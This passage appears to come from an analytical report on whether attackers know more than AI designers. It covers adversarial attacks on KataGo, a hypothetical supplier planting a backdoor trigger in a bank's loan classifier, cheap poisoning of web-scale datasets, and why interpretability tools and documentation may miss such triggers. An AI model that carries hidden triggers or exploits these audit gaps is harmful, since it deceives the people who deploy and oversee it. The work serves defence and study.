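Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can directly relate distant parts of the board. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each version.

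| Version of the Go program | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the Go program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training on rings | 97.3% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, some training on rings | 47% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65% | 4,096 | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 56% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
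| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |

All of these adversaries won by capturing rings. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits without capturing one. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no gain, in a position where a rule against repeating the board stopped KataGo from recapturing.

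The vision transformer's defeat is evidence against the part of Wu's theory that attributes the vulnerability to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect the self-play training instead, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to deal with its own weaknesses.

The defences helped somewhat. A fixed attack is easy to defend against, and new attacks took more computing power or worked less reliably. One new adversary beat the version that had been through nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits and in 4% at 4,096. But none of the defences made the program safe against an opponent who could keep training. Scientific American quotes Wu as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

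In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing like a fool. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that researchers had first set very weak programs against strong ones and that humans had then learned to copy the chaotic style, even when giving the machine nine stones. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated him in 2017, if he had known this. His remarks are not an experiment, and nobody can test the claim about AlphaGo because DeepMind retired it in 2017. His general point fits the evidence, since Wang and colleagues and others had already used ring attacks against several independently built programs.

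KataGo supports the argument's first step but complicates the later ones. Outsiders learned of a flaw before the designers did because the network was too complicated for anyone to find its weaknesses by reading the weights. They lost that advantage once they published, and Wu confirmed the flaw himself. Yet adversaries were still beating his program more than a year later. Each round of training also produces a slightly different network with different weak points. The adversary that learned to beat the May 2023 version won only 56% of its games against the 2022 version, down from 97%. Designers who fully understood one version would have to redo at least some of that work for the next.

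### Facts about the attacker

Some of what an attacker knows is about their own actions and plans, not the model. Suppose two banks buy classifiers from different suppliers, and the two files are identical. Both classifiers wrongly approve a request for $20,013. One supplier planted this flaw and plans to sell it to applicants next month. The other trained its classifier carelessly and doesn't know the flaw exists.

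Any method that examines only the model must give the same result for both banks, because their models are identical, so it cannot reveal which supplier is dishonest. Better interpretability tools would not change this, since even a perfect account of the classifier would be the same for both banks. Two suppliers would never produce identical files in practice, but the example only has to be possible to show that the weights do not contain the supplier's intentions.

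If the bank's assistant turns out to have a secret loyalty to Snoogle, that is good evidence that Snoogle tampered with it, but not proof. A competitor could have planted the loyalty to discredit Snoogle, or it could have arisen by accident, as xAI says Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk did. To find out, the bank would need to check access logs, messages and payments. Full transparency about how the model was made might include some of these records, but they would be evidence about people, not about the model.

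Attackers may also know useful facts about where a model is used. A bank employee might know that nobody double-checks loans under $25,000, or that the fraud team is short of staff in August. Either fact makes a flaw in the bank's classifier more profitable to exploit, and the designers couldn't learn either one by studying the classifier.

If every designer completely understood their model, attackers would lose the part of their advantage that comes from opacity. The people who trained the Go adversaries would no longer know anything about Wu's network that he didn't. Whoever poisoned a language model would no longer be the only one who knew the trigger, and Snoogle would no longer know more about its backdoor than others, if anyone can understand that backdoor completely. But Snoogle would still know when its customers planned to apply. The person who edited Grok's instructions could also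 know more than xAI again by making another edit, because xAI would understand the system as it was before the change.

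## What explanation methods reveal

Complexity keeps a model opaque even to designers who have all of its files, and explanation is the most direct remedy. Designers can use a model simple enough to read, compute an explanation of a complicated model's output after training, or study the network's internal calculations. Whichever they choose, they need to know how faithful the explanation is, meaning how closely it describes what the model computes. An unfaithful explanation could make the bank's analysts more confident about Snoogle's classifier without telling them anything true about it.

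### Models built to be readable

A model that people can read needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should prefer such models for decisions that can seriously harm people. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS used data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to produce a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the county's data, the model's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

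CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a fourth rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list is infeasible even for a fairly small dataset, so CORELS uses theorems to discard huge numbers of lists at once. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

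Scoring systems, which doctors have used for decades, add up a few whole-number points. Rudin gives an example that a learning algorithm produced to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release. Prior arrests add as many as three points, being 18 to 24 at release adds one, and being 40 or over subtracts one. With no prior arrests, a 45-year-old scores −1, which means a risk of 11.9%, while a 22-year-old scores 1, a risk of 50%. Anyone who thinks this is too harsh on young people can see which rule to dispute.

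Additive models are more flexible. They have the form

score = *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debts) + *f*₃(years at address) + …,

where each *f* is a curve that training fits to the data. The bank's three-field rule is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because the curves simply add up, an analyst can plot each one and see what its field contributes for every possible value. If Snoogle had delivered an additive model that approved requests for $20,013, the curve for the loan amount would have a spike at 20,013.

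The analyst would still have to notice the spike. Some additive models also include a surface for each of several pairs of fields, and researchers usually consider these surfaces readable too. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that popular methods learn surfaces with so many sudden bumps and dips that users can neither make sense of them nor compare them with expert knowledge. A spike that Snoogle had planted would be much harder to spot among hundreds of accidental ones. Koike instead forces each surface into a simple bell-like shape. On six datasets, this approach was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with them.

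Faithfulness is easy to check for a readable model because the explanation is the model. The bank only has to confirm that its computers run the printed formula, which an analyst can do by scoring some applications by hand. Rudin also argues that any explanation simpler than a black box must be wrong about it somewhere, because if the explanation matched perfectly, the bank could throw away the black box and use the explanation instead.

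Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for data whose fields already mean something to people. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) makes the same point about data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Because each of the 23 fields is already meaningful, nearly all algorithms were expected to do about equally well, and the paper uses an additive model.

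Later comparisons are less favourable to Rudin, though they don't refute her. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for spreadsheet-like data, the best version of a widely used additive model has an Elo rating of 1292, against 1569 for a neural network called RealMLP. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with that lead would win about 83% of head-to-head comparisons. But Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. *XNNTab* (2025) gives the margins on seven datasets, using a score whose maximum is 1. The best black box beats a decision tree by 0.815 to 0.787 on one dataset and by 0.638 to 0.448 on another, though on the second a new kind of network that *XNNTab* classes as fully interpretable reaches 0.634.

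The accuracy lost by using a readable model therefore varies with the data, and designers have to measure it. Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Readable methods take more effort. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets and found that those which force a model to be very small take significantly longer to train. For a loan classifier with 20 ordinary fields, the bank would probably lose little accuracy by switching to a readable model. Even a noticeable loss might be worth accepting for a model in which a supplier cannot hide a backdoor.

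This option does not exist for the bank's chat assistant. Scoring systems and additive models need fields with a stable meaning, such as income, but a word's effect depends on the words around it. Nobody has built a rule list or a set of curves that can write a usable reply to a customer. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes a similar division, with neural networks generally best where data is plentiful and additive models still competitive on tables, particularly small ones. Rudin's argument covers the models that decide loans and bail, but anyone who wants a language model has to accept a black box and try to explain it.

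### Explaining one output after training

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method, applied after training, to explain a model's output. The method works by querying the model, so it can be used on almost any model.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates a complicated model near a single input. Suppose a bank's classifier rejects a loan application. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple formula, usually linear, to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula might show that, for applicants like this one, each extra $1,000 of debt lowers the score by two points. The bank learns which fields most affected the score for applications like this one, and whether they raised or lowered it.

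SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the output among the fields. It borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when it knows only the fields in the set *S*. In practice, SHAP estimates this by keeping the applicant's own values for those fields, filling in the others from other applicants, and averaging the results. With *n* fields, the credit for field *i* is

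φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out field *i*. The second bracket is the change in the output when the model learns field *i* after those in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the fields in *S* come before *i*. The credit is therefore the average change that the field makes, over every order in which the model could learn the fields.

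Take a classifier with two fields, income and age, that outputs a probability of approval. For one applicant, the value is 0.2 with no fields, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with age alone and 0.8 with both. There are two possible orders, so each has a weight of one half:

income = ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4

age = ½ × (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.2

The credits add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.2 and 0.8. Shapley credits always add up this way, which is one reason people like them. An applicant can see that income did twice as much as age to raise the score.

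But the two credits contain less information than the four values behind them. Income alone adds 0.3 and age alone adds 0.1, yet together they add 0.6. The formula splits the extra 0.2, which comes from the combination, evenly between the fields. A model in which income always adds 0.4 and age always adds 0.2 would give this applicant the same credits. This loss of information matters for security because a trigger may be a combination of values that are harmless separately.

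The credits also describe only this applicant. Suppose the bank runs SHAP on Snoogle's classifier and on an identical copy without the backdoor. If none of the inputs SHAP tests contains the trigger, the two classifiers return the same values and receive the same explanation. Averaging the credits over 10,000 applicants gives a useful picture of how the model treats those applicants, but not of how it treats untested inputs.

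LIME has the same limitation, even though it generates new inputs. Suppose it creates 1,000 altered copies of the application, with requested amounts chosen at random from the whole dollars between $15,000 and $25,000. The chance that at least one copy has a requested amount of exactly $20,013 is about one in ten. Even if one does, a single odd point will hardly change a straight line fitted to 1,000 points.

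Counterfactual explanations fit the bank's problem better. They describe a small change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as having $1,000 less debt. For the refused applicant, the smallest such change is to ask for $13 more. If the backdoor depended on the amount alone, an analyst could find it by trying every whole-dollar amount within $1,000 of the original, which takes 2,000 runs. But Snoogle's key can change several fields at once. If it changes ten fields, each by one of 100 small amounts, there are 10²⁰ combinations. A computer that tried a million per second would need about three million years to test them all.

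Designers can partly check the faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs on new inputs. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that users cannot tell which cases those are. Even an explanation with high agreement can be unfaithful, because it can predict the outputs well using fields that the model doesn't use. For example, most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. All three are correlated in American data, so a rule based on race could reproduce such a model's outputs fairly accurately while misdescribing how it works. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would rather call such results "summaries of predictions"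 than explanations.

Another check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The standard analysis tested so many points that some matched by chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that AI research has the same problem. Methods that assign credit to inputs, and even some that examine a network's internals, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. If the bank's analysts ran their method on an untrained network and found the results equally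 convincing, they would know not to rely on the method.

Such checks assume that nobody has prepared the model for them. A dishonest model builder can make post-hoc explanations misleading.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. For each input, every neuron produces a number called its activation. The researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or a request for money. If they could name all the features and trace how each affects the others, they would have something like readable source code for the model.

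Early studies suggested that some neurons stand for more than one feature, which makes a network harder to explain. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, someone who reads one neuron at a time would see only unrelated fragments.

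Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to untangle these combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of candidate features. If *x* is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each *a* is the strength of that pattern on the current input. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of too many patterns, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input. Researchers, or another language model working for them, then read the texts on which a pattern is strongest and give it a name.

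A label based on texts shows only that the pattern and the topic occur together. To find out whether the model uses the pattern, researchers switch it off or strengthen it while the model is running and see whether the output changes as the label suggests. If analysts have labelled a pattern in the bank's assistant "Snoogle", strengthening it should make the assistant more likely to talk about Snoogle, and switching it off should make it less likely. If neither happens, the label is wrong or the pattern has very little effect.

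Sparse autoencoders leave out part of what a model does. One way to estimate how much is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much worse it predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, calculated that doing this at a single layer usually reduced a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers must use autoencoders at several layers to trace a calculation from start to finish, which could reduce performance further. These figures are for autoencoders from 2024, but they are a warning that a list of readable features can look complete while missing much of what the model has learned, possibly including a backdoor.

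### Whether single neurons are readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped introduce the idea of superposition, now thinks he misread the evidence for it. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. They estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

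Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle to how a neuron develops during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions. He warns against taking the 90% too literally, since it depends on what counts as one function and how many weak activations the researchers include.

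A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports this view with more measurements, taken on the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they measured for each token, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

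Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons do to a model's output as well as what activates them. They switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a fact is spread over many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to it.

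One of their examples shows how an ordinary description of what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. A neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts would see two unrelated topics, and an automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

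*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far these results extend. It measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, an analyst would need 79 hours to read the descriptions of all the neurons used for a single token in the largest model. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested. But even if each neuron is readable on its own, a person may still be unable to predict what 286,000 of them will do together.

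For the argument about malicious actors, the choice of test texts matters more than the number of neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents produced Goodfire's results and wants the methods tested on gibberish, malicious prompts and odd strings that make models misbehave. This seems right, because loss is an average over ordinary text. If a trigger phrase appears once in a billion words, switching off every neuron that reacts to it would have almost no effect on the average, however much the backdoor mattered to the person who planted it. The Microsoft researchers mentioned earlier planted their backdoor in dormant neurons, which people analysing strong activations on ordinary text would have little reason to examine.

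In work by Tigges and colleagues, agents used descriptions of neurons to write passages that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. An analyst could use the same method to look for unusual triggers, but it tests one neuron at a time and starts from a description that may leave out the important part.

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and judge their success by whether it fails questions on the subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neuron readings to check this, and found that most of the methods it tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A designer who relied on the test scores would have believed the knowledge was gone, while an attacker might have known how to get it back.

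### Testing explanations by what they predict

A true explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) used this idea to test several interpretability tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. The researchers began with 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations between people and chatbots, and had Google's Gemma-3-27B answer each one 30 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour in the answers and edited the prompts to investigate its causes.

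One prompt contained a short program with a function, randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names were evidently the cause, because the mistake appeared in one of 30 answers after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

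The researchers turned these experiments into 1,294 claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept true claims only if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false claims only if it had changed the rate by at most 15. A model that had not seen the outcome then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features with their labels.

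Each score in the table is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
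| Also a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The researchers tried more tool calls, other settings and a different target model, and had an AI agent spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools, but none of this helped.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With Opus 4.8 as the predictor, each tool reversed its answer on 8% to 16% of claims, but the corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel the user had never mentioned, "xqc", because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor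 wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. More generally, the descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. In a sample of 479 true claims, they explicitly stated the cause for only three.

The result is strong evidence against relying on these tools to explain everyday behaviour, but it doesn't cover every kind of interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors intervene on the prompt or the network, because that would have come close to letting them run the experiment whose result they had to predict. The study therefore excluded the intervention tests that mechanistic researchers trust most. It also did not test descriptions of single neurons. Karvonen and colleagues note that the same kinds of tools have helped in auditing contests,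 where researchers train a hidden quirk into a model for others to find.

Editing the prompt and watching what happened, on the other hand, often led to a convincing explanation for one or two dollars per investigation, although the researchers warn that many of these explanations are probably incomplete. A designer who has noticed an odd behaviour can therefore learn a lot about its cause without examining the model's internals.

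Asking a model to explain itself doesn't seem to be an easier way to understand it. The researchers trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's, using the same amount and kind of data. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. Some earlier work in a narrower setting had found that models do have an advantage in predicting themselves.

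### Behaviour nobody has noticed

Karvonen and colleagues investigated a behaviour only if it appeared in at least 30% of the answers to some prompt in their collection. This threshold was sensible because rarer behaviour is hard to measure with 30 answers. But such a collection might never trigger a backdoor, which would leave the investigator with nothing to explain.

Explanations of noticed behaviour cover only particular inputs, such as why the classifier refused this applicant or why Gemma misread this program. To rule out a backdoor, the bank needs to know that the classifier follows the bank's intentions on every possible application, and no number of correct explanations can establish that. Even if the analysts have correctly explained 10,000 decisions, they can't conclude anything about the next one without assuming that the classifier works the same way there, and Snoogle built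 the backdoor so that this assumption would fail.

Analysts can draw conclusions about a readable model that hold for every possible input, including applications that nobody has ever submitted. The bank's three-field rule uses only income, debts and years at an address, so the requested amount, whether $20,013 or any other sum, cannot change its decision. If an additive model does include the amount, the analysts can find the highest and lowest points of the curve for that field. Changing the amount can never move the score by more than the difference between them.

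A list naming a network's features or neurons would support such conclusions only if it were complete and the names were exact. Cammarata's estimates, though impressive for a field that could interpret almost nothing in 2023, leave 2–4% of poles unexplained. In a network with a million neurons, each with two poles, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. A description that usually predicts when a neuron activates may also fail in the rare cases that an attacker would look for.

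Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people should worry less about how a model works and more about how it behaves. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and Shen thinks that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it. This is persuasive when designers can collect plenty of examples of the situations the model will face. But Snoogle's customers choose their applications after the bank has finished testing, and they pick ones it didn't test. Shen also counts mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour as evidence, and a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For the three-field rule, a one-line proof shows that the requested amount doesn't matter. LIME, SHAP and current methods for reading neurons provide no such proof for a network with 12,301 weights and biases, let alone one with billions.

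## Whether documentation gives designers a shared understanding

Suppose one of the bank's analysts understood the classifier completely. The argument's third step is that every designer would then share that understanding. But the analyst's colleagues have not done the analyst's work, so they depend on what the analyst tells them or writes down. The analyst in turn depends on notes by the people who gathered the data and ran the tests. The third step therefore holds only if knowledge passes reliably from one person to another, usually through documents.

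### Three ways for a group to know something

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) distinguishes several senses in which a group can know a fact. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members would know it after pooling what they know. It has mutual knowledge if every member knows the fact. It has common knowledge if everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

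Suppose the bank drops Snoogle and trains its own classifier each month on records of past loans, which a data broker supplies in 12 files. In March the bank's data engineer knows that file 7 now comes from a new source and that nothing else about the training has changed since February. A tester finds that the March classifier approves hopeless applications if the requested amount ends in 013, which the February classifier did not do. The engineer hasn't seen these approvals, and the tester hasn't heard about file 7.

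There are four possibilities. In *a*, the March classifier is normal. In the others it approves the odd applications, because of the new file 7 (*b*), a change to the training code (*c*) or a change to the training settings (*d*). The engineer cannot rule out *a* or *b*, and the tester cannot rule out *b*, *c* or *d*. Only one possibility is on both lists:

{*a*, *b*} ∩ {*b*, *c*, *d*} = {*b*}.

The two of them have distributed knowledge that file 7 is the cause, but neither of them knows it, and the classifier goes on approving the loans. An attacker who planted bad records in file 7 would know that it is the cause. So if the third step guaranteed only distributed knowledge, an attacker could still know more than any single designer.

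Mutual knowledge would remove this advantage. The bank could create that knowledge by emailing all its designers about file 7, provided they all read and understood the email.

The argument needs mutual knowledge rather than common knowledge, because an attacker's advantage depends on what the designers know about the model, not on what they know about each other. Common knowledge matters when people have to act together. Suppose the bank runs the classifier in two data centres, and shutting down only one would give customers contradictory decisions. Each centre's manager wants to be sure that the other will act too. They could be sure if they met, because each would see the other hear the news. Halpern and Moses proved that emails that might get lost can't give them this certainty, because however many confirmations they exchange, whoever sends the last one can't be sure that it arrived.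 Real managers act on less certainty than this.

Sharing documents can also reveal only what the designers' combined facts imply, which is called their distributed knowledge. In the original example, nothing the bank's staff knew together implied Snoogle's backdoor, so sharing all their notes would not have revealed it. If Snoogle's engineers also count as designers, the larger group has distributed knowledge of the backdoor, but the engineers who know about it won't share it.

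### What the documents contain

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting datasets with datasheets, an idea borrowed from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. A datasheet describes why people made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who maintains it.

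A model card describes a finished model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) that each card state the model's intended uses, the data behind it, its limits, and its test results for different groups of people. A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and instructions around the model. AI companies publish long system cards with their major releases, and much of their content is about safety tests.

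Data provenance records show where each file came from, who has changed it and what licence covers it. Some also include a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows why hashes are useful. Some huge image datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can put different pictures there. The researchers estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two popular datasets in 2022. Users would detect the swap if they compared each download with a hash recorded when the list was compiled. But a hash only shows whether a file has changed, not whether the change is harmful or the original was already bad.

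| Document | What it could record about the bank's March classifier | Knowledge it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Someone replaced file 7 in March | Distributed, until someone looks it up |
| Datasheet | The new source of file 7 and how the broker collected it | Mutual, among those who read it |
| Model card | Approvals of hopeless applications for amounts ending in 013 | Mutual, among those who read it |
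| System card | The same approvals, and whether any later check stops them | Mutual, and close to common if everyone discusses it openly |

Even if the bank has all these documents and they are accurate, people might not connect the engineer's entry about file 7 with the tester's entry about odd approvals, because the two entries are in different documents kept for different readers. The bank could help by making one person responsible for comparing every odd result with a list of what changed since the last normal version.

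Documentation is often missing or wrong. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for others. The people who made the datasets could easily have supplied this information.

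A document contains only what its author knows and is willing to write. The engineer cannot document the effect of file 7 without knowing about it, and Snoogle would leave its backdoor out of any model card. If every designer at the bank read that card, they would all share the false belief that the classifier had no hidden behaviour. Such a shared belief helps attackers, because designers reassured by a document have less reason to look further.

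### How much companies publish

Designers who build on another company's model depend on what that company discloses. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as a model's data sources, its test results and how people use it. The mean score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14.

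The fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they added new topics and raised the standard for several old ones, so that a company would score only for useful information. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these low scores, the mean for 2025 would be about 49. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

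Still, some companies clearly became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

Training data is one of the topics companies disclose least about, and it is where a poisoner would hide something. Only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to reproduce its training data and let external parties such as auditors see it. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make up for this lack of disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release weights, but their average score was 30. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

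The scores measure what companies tell the public, so they are weak evidence of what their designers know. xAI could keep meticulous records, share them with every engineer and still score 14. Few engineers at a company that scored 95 might have read the documents that earned the points. But if the bank bought a chat assistant, it would have to rely on whatever its supplier disclosed.

### What European law requires

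The European Union's AI Act requires some documentation for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes three documents that providers of these models must prepare. The first is a technical file on the model's design, training, testing, data and energy use, which the provider must give to the Commission's AI Office on request. The second describes the model's abilities and limits for companies that build products on it. The third is a public summary of the content used for training.

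These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also fine providers for false, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to 2027 and 2028, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

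The public summaries were a failure in the first year, when the Commission had no power to impose fines. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for them in January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they gave four of the five a passing grade. The best came from Swiss AI, for its open model Apertus, and the one that failed was for Microsoft's Phi. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none by March. The largest companies have the means to write a good summary, since small teams can do it.

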